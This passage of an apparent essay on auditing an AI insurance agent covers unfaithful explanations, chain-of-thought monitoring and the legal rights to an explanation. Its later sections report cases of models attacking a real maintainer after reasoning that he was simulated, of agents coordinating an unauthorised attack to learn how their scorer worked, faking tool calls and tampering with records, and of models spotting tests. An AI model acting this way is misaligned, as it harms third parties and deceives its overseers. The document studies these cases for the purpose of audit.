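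The disclosure rates are probably too low. Hao and colleagues counted a reply as disclosure only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. They also seem to have asked the question after every altered run, including those in which the item had stayed on the list and there was nothing to disclose. This could have lowered the rate considerably for DeepSeek-R1 with plausible reasons, but very little for Qwen3-8B with extreme ones. The inserted reasons were also artificial, and an agent may more readily disclose its ordinary reasons for refusing a claim.

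### Evidence that explanations help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that planted hints mainly expose weaknesses that better models will not have. They measured how much a model's explanation helps other models predict its answers. They gave 18 models short profiles, such as those of heart patients or employees who might quit, and made 7,000 comparisons between a model's answer for one profile and its answer for another that differed in one or two facts.

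Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests a model's explanations draw on some information about itself that other models lack.

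Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading: they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. An auditor who read only the first explanation would have seen a neutral principle and no sign that sex had affected the choice.

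Such cases were not typical. When models predicted people's incomes, a change in education made a misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changes in sex, race or age had almost no effect. Most of the misleading explanations seem to have come from difficulty describing a complicated judgement rather than hiding a bias.

Karvonen and colleagues had less success with behaviour that was harder to anticipate. They asked an AI agent to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Some versions of the agent saw only the conversation, and others could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions, although all three had helped uncover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. The tools often detected both the cause and the behaviour but almost never the link between them.

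Training models on the results of such experiments helped more. They became better at predicting their own behaviour, including in kinds of cases they had not practised on. Training them to write explanations had mixed results. Anyone with access to the model can also make the edit directly instead of asking the model to predict its effect, and a full investigation of one behaviour costs about $1 to $2.

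The two studies are compatible. A profile with a dozen facts contains few possible reasons for an answer, so a model can often name the right one. A conversation, or a claim file with letters and medical reports, contains many more possible reasons. An older study, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), had already found that faithfulness varied with the model and the task.

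### Monitoring without complete faithfulness

A chain of thought can be useful even if it is incomplete. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI distinguish faithfulness from monitorability. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another AI model, can predict something about a system's behaviour from the text. If a model doing long multiplication never writes down that 2 × 2 = 4, its text is not fully faithful, but a monitor that can do the multiplication itself can still follow it. Guan and colleagues consider full faithfulness too strict a requirement and perhaps impossible to measure.

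The results have been good by this looser standard. In almost all of the 13 evaluations in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor, though the results on a test for flattery were poor. The researchers also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint. The reasoning the models wrote before replying was more useful to the monitor than the replies, which fits what Hao and colleagues found.

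*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) tests whether a person can follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly on both. The test does not cover models that try to evade monitoring.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found in three models that good results on faithfulness don't guarantee good results on monitorability, or the reverse. When the models looked for security flaws in code, measurements of their internal activity showed that relevant information was present and affected the output, but a monitor that had the correct answer did no better than one that always guessed the most common result. When the models answered factual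 questions that came with a hint from an authority, the monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

More recently, however, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the company's more detailed report, which shows that monitorability also fell on the standard evaluations, where nobody had encouraged the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI concludes that auditors will need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

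Future models may write less of their reasoning in words. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped transformers. The experts worry less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the design until nobody can read a model's reasoning.

### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people who make such decisions should use models that are interpretable by design rather than try to explain black boxes. She thinks explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do serious harm.

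The insurer's scoring model could be a table of points, with three points for filing more than ten days late, two for a missing invoice, and any claim that reaches five refused. Nobody would need a separate explanation of why a claim scored five, so there would be no explanation to test for faithfulness. An auditor could quickly see that disability was not in the table, though a listed item might still act as a proxy for it.

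The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate, and Krishna and colleagues note that complex models such as deep neural networks often are more accurate. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, and that most people never try to build an interpretable model. The insurer can test this on its own claims by building both kinds of model and comparing their errors.

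The limited scope of interpretable models is a harder problem. A table of points can't read a doctor's letter or detect that two invoices contradict each other, and no interpretable model can yet do the work of a language model. The insurer could use a language model to extract the filing date, the amount and the type of damage from each file, then apply a readable rule to decide the claim. The auditor could check the rule by reading it, but would still need the pairs of claims, because the language model might record a filing date differently for a claimant with a disability. Comparing the facts extracted from the two claims in a pair would show exactly which one had changed.

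## How much an explanation should count as evidence

No interpretable model can yet do the agent's work, so the auditor has to decide how much weight to give explanations that may not reflect how the agent reached its decisions. Suppose an agent refuses a disabled person's application and gives late filing as the reason. If it would give that reason equally often whether or not the disability caused the refusal, the explanation has no weight as evidence of the cause.

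### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians measure the weight of evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Take the claim that the disability caused a particular refusal:

likelihood ratio = P(explanation | the disability caused the refusal) / P(explanation | it did not)

The auditor then updates the odds of a violation:

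odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the auditor already thinks there is a 20% probability that one refusal was a violation, which is odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Suppose also that an agent that uses the disability cites it as a reason 25% of the time, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned its hints in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and that an agent that doesn't use the disability never cites it.

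The agent explains the refusal without mentioning the disability. It would do so 75% of the time if the disability was the cause and 100% of the time if not, so the ratio is 0.75. The odds fall to 0.1875, a probability of about 16%. The same calculation for 1,000 such refusals looks like this:

| | Agent admits using the disability | Agent does not mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability caused the refusal | 50 | 150 | 200 |
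| Disability did not cause it | 0 | 800 | 800 |

Of the 950 explanations that do not admit a violation, 150 (15.8%) come from cases where one occurred. All 50 admissions come from such cases, so on these assumptions a single admission is enough to establish a violation.

### Why an admission outweighs a denial

An agent's silence about a violation is weak evidence that none occurred, because the agent would usually be silent whether or not it broke the rule. This evidence gets stronger only slowly as the agent becomes more candid. If the agent admitted 70% of its violations, about the average in Young's study of hints, its silence would lower the probability that it broke the rule from 20% to 7%. To lower that probability to 0.1%, the agent would have to admit 99.6% of its violations, and no model in that study reached 90%.

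An admission is strong evidence only if false admissions are rare. If the agent wrongly cites the disability in 1% of its lawful refusals, the table would include eight false admissions, and the probability of a violation after an admission would drop to 86%. At a 5% error rate, the probability would drop to 56%.

These figures also depend on the initial suspicion of 20%. Suppose the auditor instead searches 100,000 refusals for admissions, and the disability caused 100 of those refusals. With a false-admission rate of 1%, the search would find 25 true admissions and 999 false ones. An auditor who searches in bulk therefore needs to test each admission before relying on it.

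Neither rate is fixed for a given agent. In Young's study, models acknowledged some kinds of hint more than twice as often as others, and the rate for disabilities in insurance claims could be different. If the insurer instructs the agent never to mention a disability, the admission rate may fall to zero, and silence would then carry no weight as evidence. A leading question such as "Did you refuse her because of her disability?" may raise the admission rate, since models tend to give answers that please the person asking.

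Asking repeatedly helps less than the formula implies. If ten silences were independent, their combined ratio would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06, which would cut the suspicion to 1.4%. But the same model reading the same file will tend to give the same explanation, so the tenth silence may add almost no evidence to the first.

The paired tests show fairly reliably whether the disability made a difference, so the auditor can use them to estimate both rates. The agent's explanations for pairs where the decision changed give the admission rate, and its explanations for the other pairs give the rate of false admissions. With only seven changed pairs, the estimate of the admission rate would be very rough.

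### When the insurer chooses the explanation

The insurer may also choose which explanations the auditor sees. Suppose it generates five for the same refusal and hands over the most favourable. If the agent broke the rule and each explanation has an independent 25% chance of containing an admission, at least one of the five will still be clean 99.9% of the time. The ratio is then almost exactly 1, and the suspicion stays at 20%.

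*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this problem goes well beyond picking from a list. The paper distinguishes cooperative contexts, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refused loan. Because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, the bank has an incentive to give one that nobody can contest. The paper argues that the decisions of complicated models have no single correct explanation against which an examiner could check the bank's. The bank can therefore steer the explanation without lying, by choosing the explanation method, the method's settings, the reference data that SHAP uses as a baseline, or the model itself. For example, two models of diabetes patients agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP explained them differently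 even for a patient on whom they agreed.

Counterfactual explanations leave just as much choice over which one to present. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every person in a standard credit dataset that has 20 facts about each.

The insurer's scoring model shows how much the reference data can matter. It gave a score of 0.90 to a late claimant with a disability, 0.30 to a late claimant without one, and 0.10 to anyone on time. SHAP divides the 0.90 differently depending on the claimant chosen for comparison:

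| Reference claimant | Share for late filing | Share for disability |
|---|---|---|
| On time, no disability | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| On time, with a disability | 0.80 | 0 |
| Late, no disability | 0 | 0.60 |

The insurer could defend the second row as a comparison with other claimants who have disabilities. Its arithmetic would be correct, but it would be reporting that the disability contributed nothing to the refusal, even though the insurer would have paid the claim if the claimant had not had the disability.

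#### Whether the argument survives full access

If the auditor has the model and the data and runs the explanation method without the insurer's help, the insurer no longer controls the method, the settings or the reference data, but it still chose the model. Many explanation methods feed a model unrealistic inputs, and a developer can change how the model responds to those inputs without changing any real decision. Bordt and colleagues think a code review could expose some deliberate tricks of this kind, but they doubt an examiner could object to the choice of one reasonable model over another.

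Their main reply is that access makes explanations redundant. An examiner who can query the model can test it for discrimination directly, and even full access to the source code won't reveal which explanation is correct.

Bordt and colleagues are right that the auditor should test the agent directly, but their claim that no explanation is correct matters less for Rule B than for a loan applicant who wants to know the "real" reason. The third row of the table shows whether this claim would have been paid without the disability, a question that has a single answer apart from chance variation, unlike the question of which fact counted most. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as the examiner designs and runs them.

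The argument that explanations are redundant also assumes that the auditor knows what to test. A claim file may contain hundreds of details, and an explanation might point the auditor to an overlooked wheelchair invoice. Bordt and colleagues accept explanations for debugging and discovery where everyone shares a goal, and an auditor who runs the explanation method for the audit's own purposes is in much the same position. Their argument therefore rules out treating the insurer's explanation as proof of compliance, but the auditor can still use explanations to decide where to look.

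### What gives an explanation more weight

An explanation is stronger evidence when an agent that broke the rule would have been less likely to produce it, or when the insurer had less chance to select it.

If the insurer stores the agent's chain of thought at the moment of the decision and an outside witness keeps the hash, nobody can replace it with a more favorable one after the claimant complains. The stored text may still be unfaithful, but it is at least what the agent wrote at the time.

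Testing what the explanation predicts is a more demanding check. If the agent refused the claim for lateness, as it says, it should also refuse other claims filed twelve days late. The auditor can give it five comparable claims from people without disabilities. If the agent applies the deadline to everyone, it will refuse all five. If it excuses most of these people and refuses only 30% of their late claims, it will refuse all five 0.24% of the time. Five refusals would then reduce a suspicion of 20% to about 0.06%, a much larger reduction than the agent's silence produced. But if the agent excuses only one late claim in ten, the same five refusals would reduce the suspicion only to about 13%, and the auditor would need to test many more claims.

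An independent record can confirm the facts in an explanation, but this adds weight only if the record would have looked different had the explanation been false. Suppose an agent refuses an insurance claim and explains that the claim arrived twelve days late. Proof of the late arrival adds no weight, because the record would be the same if the agent had refused for another reason. If the agent had instead cited a missing invoice, and the insurer's mail server showed that the invoice arrived the day before the refusal, the auditor would know that the stated ground was wrong. The agent might still have refused for that reason, having overlooked the invoice.

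The auditor can also replay the decision by restoring the agent to a point shortly before it acted, changing the fact that the explanation relies on, and letting the agent continue. For a single refusal, this adds little to a paired test. It is more useful when an agent has worked for hours and its explanation concerns what it believed along the way.

### Replaying an attack with the facts changed

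In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 while it had internet access. The model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. It called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute was not yet sure how far the model had believed this.

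If the belief was driving the attack, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the model submitted its code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was an unrelated person or that the model was on the real internet.

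They then ran the model with each edited summary. In some runs, the model resumed its task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied the responses. In others, they asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

With about four edits, the model answered more often than not that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. Even with all 16 edits, it attacked in every run in which it resumed the task. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

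The evidence changed the model's stated view but not its conduct, so a sincere mistake about the maintainer cannot fully explain what it did. An auditor who had only interviewed the model would have heard a sound judgement about the harm and wrongly expected the model to stop. The replays do not show why it continued. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may work less well on long, difficult tasks than on direct questions, but they would need details of the training to check this.

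The size of the gap depends on what the researchers asked. Six of the seven tested models often attacked in situations where, by their own answers, an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

#### Justifications with a ratio of 1

Mythos 5 often defended its belief with evidence that could not support it. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of justification that they judged clearly invalid, and all 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

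The researchers take this as support for motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue. Honest mistakes would presumably favor stopping in some cases too. But the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, so they may have been quicker to notice bad arguments that the maintainer wasn't.

The model wrote many of these justifications in its chain of thought before it acted, so reasoning written before an action can be misleading too. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, in an earlier incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

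#### Where a replay can mislead

A replay's result can depend on where it starts. In replays for Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), researchers added a warning about harm to real people to the model's notes. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), a warning before the attack began cut the share of runs in which the model started it from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. An auditor would need replays from several points to see that the model mostly heeded such information before the attack but largely ignored it afterwards.

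A model may also notice that it is in a replay. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of their study because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Anthropic models, but they think this may be partly because it suspected its alignment was being tested.

### Inferring a motive from a thousand transcripts

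METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, faced a similar question but could not replay anything. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They might have wanted to steal the answers to the test or to learn how its automated scorer worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that learning how the scorer worked was probably the main motive.

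Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board that the agents had used to coordinate. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the researchers could compare an agent's reasoning with what it told the others.

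The best evidence for the motive is that the agents had little to gain from stealing answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the "flag", the piece of data that proves success, for any of their tasks. But they thought the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag, so they had a strong reason to find out how the scorer worked. An agent that only wanted answers would have been much less likely to write page after page about the scorer.

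OpenAI had not implemented the check that the agents feared. An investigator who looked only at the real scorer would have seen no reason for the agents to worry about such a check, and might well have concluded that the explanation was theft. The agents' chains of thought revealed their false belief, which no description of the test could have shown.

The agents' written reasoning also has some credibility because they seemed uninterested in altering it. Many looked for ways to tamper with the record of their actions, but they apparently did not expect the scorer to read their reasoning. They wrote openly there about faking evidence, which they would be unlikely to do if they were trying to hide their motives from a reader.

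METR's evidence has several weaknesses:

- About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the recorded command was not the one that ran. METR found only small, obvious tests but could not rule out subtler ones.
- OpenAI had shut down the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so the researchers could not question it or rerun its decisions.
- The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and METR worries that its summaries were too charitable.

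METR checked how complete its data was by tracing a random sample of 100 messages to the transcripts. It estimates that it had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board, so missing records are probably a smaller problem than misread ones. Researchers could have tested the motive by running a replay in which they told some agents that the scorer checked only the flag, then seeing whether those agents still joined the attack.

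### Leads, challenges and the last step of a proof

An auditor can use an explanation of any quality as a lead. If the agent gives lateness as its reason, the auditor can test late claims. If SHAP gives a large share to a type of invoice, the auditor can look for claims with that type of invoice. These tests can prove violations, but the auditor must keep them out of the 3,000 random pairs, because claims chosen for looking suspicious will exaggerate the violation rate.

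A claimant can use an explanation to contest a refusal, even if the explanation is unfaithful. Once the insurer gives late filing as its ground, it is committed to a claim that the claimant might disprove with a postal receipt. Without a stated ground, the claimant would have to guess what to challenge. Bordt and colleagues warn, however, that the insurer can choose a ground that is true and hard to dispute.

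An explanation usually adds little proof beyond what a good test provides. Suppose the auditor removes the disability from the suspicious claim and the agent then pays it. If the agent changes its answer by chance in 1 in 500 repeated runs, the likelihood ratio for this result is about 500, and the suspicion rises from 20% to 99.2%. If the agent's explanation also leaves out the disability, the suspicion falls only to 98.9%. An admission would raise it to 99.97%, even with a false-admission rate of 1%.

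Explanations matter more for claims that the auditor cannot test in pairs, such as the wheelchair repair claim. Suppose the stored chain of thought for that refusal includes the remark that wheelchair users make too many claims, and a witnessed hash shows that nobody has altered the text. The auditor has good grounds to find a violation if the agent pays bicycle repair bills of the same size and refuses the wheelchair claim less often when the auditor deletes the remark and replays the decision. If the only reason in the chain of thought is the late filing, the auditor still can't tell whether the agent complied.

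## What the law asks of an explanation

The law may require an insurer to explain a refusal so that the claimant can understand and challenge it, even if the explanation proves little about the refusal's cause. A company may also offer an explanation to a court or an auditor as evidence that it obeyed another rule, such as Rule B. The legal requirements for these two uses differ, and a letter that satisfies the claimant's right to an explanation can be almost worthless as evidence.

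### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if it needs them for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

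The insurer's agent refuses claims on its own, and a refusal can cost the claimant money owed under a policy, so these rules very probably apply. The insurer could not easily avoid them by buying a score from another company and having its staff follow it. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA. Under that ruling, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when dealing with a customer.

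### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case on the right began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in court papers as CK, after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as insufficient. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it argued that a trade secret excused it from saying more. In 2019 an Austrian federal court found the information it had given her inadequate.

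CK then tried to have the judgment enforced. The City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, turned her down on the ground that the company had met its duty, although it had told her nothing new since the judgment. She sued again, and the second court appointed an expert, who concluded that the company owed her at least:

- the personal data that went into her score
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
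- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the company had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. The court had reason to want this check because it saw clear signs that the company's information was wrong. That information showed CK to have very good credit, but the actual profiling had rated her unable to pay €10 a month.

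The Austrian court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, how much the company had to disclose. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the complexity of its calculations doesn't excuse the company from explaining them. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The right exists mainly to let people contest a decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The judges suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

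The important words for an auditor are "actually applied". A clear account of a procedure that the company did not use fails the test, so EU law in effect requires an explanation to be faithful to the procedure used. But the ruling gives CK limited means of checking whether it is. She is entitled to a short account in plain language, which need not include the full algorithm, and she has no automatic right to the other people's scores that the expert wanted for comparison.

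A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a business secret, but the Court of Justice ruled this out because the balance depends on the case. The insurer therefore couldn't withhold the agent's instructions from the authority simply by calling them secret, although the claimant might never see them.

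### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 86* creates a second right, against the deployer (the organisation that uses an AI system). It applies when the deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person is then entitled to a "clear and meaningful" explanation from the deployer of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

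Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even when a decision is not fully automated. A bank employee who reads a high-risk system's credit assessment and then refuses the loan would still owe an explanation. The insurer's agent is probably not high-risk, so a claimant would have to rely on the GDPR.

The start date of Article 86 is not entirely certain. The published text gives August 2, 2026. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, the amending law that postponed the Act's high-risk requirements, left this general date unchanged and delayed only certain duties and categories of system. On that reading, Article 86 already applies. But the requirements for Annex III systems start only in December 2027, and a deployer could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

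### Refused credit in the United States

American lenders that refuse someone credit must explain why in an adverse-action notice. Under guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the notice must give specific reasons, include the principal ones and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The word "actually" has the same role here as in the European ruling. The CFPB sees the notices as a way to prevent and identify discrimination, and to help people correct mistakes or improve their credit.

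The CFPB has held for years that lenders must explain credit denials even when their models are opaque. *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), on the law-firm blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, reports that the duty applies equally to black-box models, though it also describes the guidance as showing "overt suspicion" of AI. The CFPB's position seems unchanged. According to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, a circular of May 5, 2026 repeats that lenders must give specific, accurate reasons even if their models are proprietary or uninterpretable.

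Another change may make those reasons matter more. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a rule in force since July 21, 2026 that removes the "effects test" from the regulation on equal credit. Under that test, a lending policy could be unlawful because it harmed one group more, whatever the lender's reasons. Applicants who rely on the regulation can no longer win by showing unequal outcomes alone. They are more likely to need evidence of why the lender refused, and the notice may be the only such evidence they have.

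### An accurate letter about an unlawful refusal

Suppose the insurer writes to the claimant who has a disability and filed twelve days late. It explains that it refused the claim for lateness, lists the data it used (the filing date, the invoices and the medical report), and adds that it would have paid if the claim had been on time.

The refusal can break Rule B even if all of this is true. With the scoring model described earlier, the agent would have paid this claim if it had arrived on time, but it would also have paid the late claim if the claimant had not had a disability.

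The letter has a good chance of meeting the European duty because it identifies the data and a change that would have altered the result. A strict judge could object that the disability's effect was one of the principles actually applied, so the insurer had to disclose it. The strict judge's reading seems better, but an insurer that has never tested pairs of claims may not know about the effect, and its staff could sign the letter in good faith.

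A duty to give the principal reasons, like the one American lenders have, would leave a similar gap. If the insurer used SHAP with another claimant with a disability as the reference, it would have to list only lateness.

Suppose the insurer sends 10,000 such letters, and in 30 cases it would have paid the claim if the claimant had not been disabled. That is 3 violations per 1,000 refusals, three times the rate Rule B allows. Someone who checked every letter against its file would find them all accurate and detect no violations. The results from the auditor's 3,000 pairs would contradict the insurer's claim of compliance about 79% of the time and would almost never support it.

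### How American courts test expert evidence

If the insurer were sued in a US federal court, it might call an expert to present a SHAP chart as proof that disability played no part. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 would require the insurer to show that, more likely than not, the expert's testimony:

- will help the judge or jury
- rests on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
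- applies them reliably to the facts of the case

Lawyers call this the *Daubert* test, after a Supreme Court decision that lists testing and error rates among the factors for judges to consider.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) collects early decisions about experts who used AI. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a federal court in Delaware excluded a damages expert who couldn't explain how one tool had calculated the importance of patents. He understood a second tool, but he had given its input factors equal weight without connecting them to a patent's value, and the court found that unreliable too. In *Weber*, a New York state court rejected damages calculations that an expert had checked with Microsoft Copilot, because he couldn't recall his prompt or identify the sources. The court also tried Copilot and got a different figure each time. But in *Ferlito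 v. Harbor Freight*, a court admitted an engineer's opinion about a log-splitting maul because he had used ChatGPT only to confirm a conclusion he had already reached.

The second half of *Jackson* is the closest parallel to the SHAP chart. The insurer's expert could explain how SHAP works and still fail to connect it to the disputed question of whether the agent would have paid without the disability. Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP did about as well as random guessing on related questions. If the same expert presented the 3,000 pairs with a stated error rate, a judge would have much better grounds to admit them.

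### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a party can try to avoid it by offering an AI system's output directly, or through a technician who ran the system but knows nothing about its reliability. The hearsay rule probably doesn't help either, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

The committee published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 to close this gap. If a party offers "machine-generated evidence" without an expert, and Rule 702 would apply if a witness gave the same evidence, the court may admit it only if it meets Rule 702's four requirements. The proposed rule exempts "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

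Of 59 public comments, three supported the rule outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Judge Paul Grimm and Professor Maura Grossman, who were in favour, wrote that parties often call the wrong person to vouch for technical evidence. The opponents had different objections. Lawyers for Civil Justice found the rule too permissive and asked for a presumption that only an expert can introduce a machine's opinion. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice feared the rule would cover ordinary location data and surveillance footage. It also reports worries that poorer litigants couldn't afford the experts. The magistrate judges' association preferred to wait and see which problems arose.

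The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A related fear is that it would let in AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered convincingly that "the status quo already allows this" (quoted in Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*).

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) redrafted the rule in May. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machines and requires advance notice to the other side. An expert must ordinarily explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. In the accompanying note, the committee tells judges to consider what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. It also suggests warning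 jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. In the Post Office cases, by contrast, English law presumed that computer evidence was reliable.

The redraft is not law and may never be. The committee declined to publish it for comment, and its parent committee took no action in June. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that speakers at expert panels in Boston on October 15 struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years from taking effect.

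#### When nobody can explain the system

The redraft's note also covers systems whose results nobody can explain. In such cases, a judge should usually find that the party offering the output has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing, for example with validation studies, that the system has a low error rate.

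Legal scholars disagree about whether a test can replace an explanation in this way. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito, whom the agenda book quotes, would exclude the output of neural networks because a judge can't trace how the input led to the conclusion. They cite a system that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background of the husky pictures. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney would accept good independent tests instead. They borrow a question from two AI researchers, who ask whether you would rather board an experimental aircraft with a detailed explanation of its safety or one that has completed 100 flights but has no guaranteed explanation.

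Feigenson and Carney have the better argument for Rule B, because the paired test measures what the rule prohibits. The husky example shows how a poor test can mislead. If every test picture of a husky contains snow, the system will pass, then fail on the first husky photographed on grass. The committee's note therefore includes the question of whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. With an explanation that pointed to the snow, the testers would have known which pictures to add.

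### What reasons are good for

The claimant's letter can help to expose a violation of Rule B, but it can't prove that the insurer obeyed the rule. In CK's case, the explanation she received did not fit the decision, which gave the Austrian court grounds to doubt the company's account. Without a right to an explanation, she would have known only that the operator had refused her.

A stated reason also lets a supervisor compare cases. If the insurer tells claimants that it refuses claims filed twelve days late, the supervisor can search the insurer's paid claims for others filed at least that late. Finding 400 would show that lateness alone does not lead to a refusal. Some of those claimants may have had a good excuse, such as a stay in hospital, but the insurer would have to explain the rest. The European practice of sending protected information to an authority is useful here because a single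 claimant could not make this comparison without seeing other people's data.

Critics of reason-giving can point to the same case. The City of Vienna decided that the company had done its duty even though a court had already found the company's explanation inadequate. An authority that checks only whether the customer received an explanation will keep making this mistake, especially when the letter is well written. A supervisor should therefore enforce the duty to give reasons but not count the letters as evidence that the insurer complied with Rule B. In CK's case, the authority could have seen the problem by comparing the explanation with the outcome. The company had described her credit as very good, yet the operator had refused her a contract for €10 a month.

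## When an audit should be adversarial

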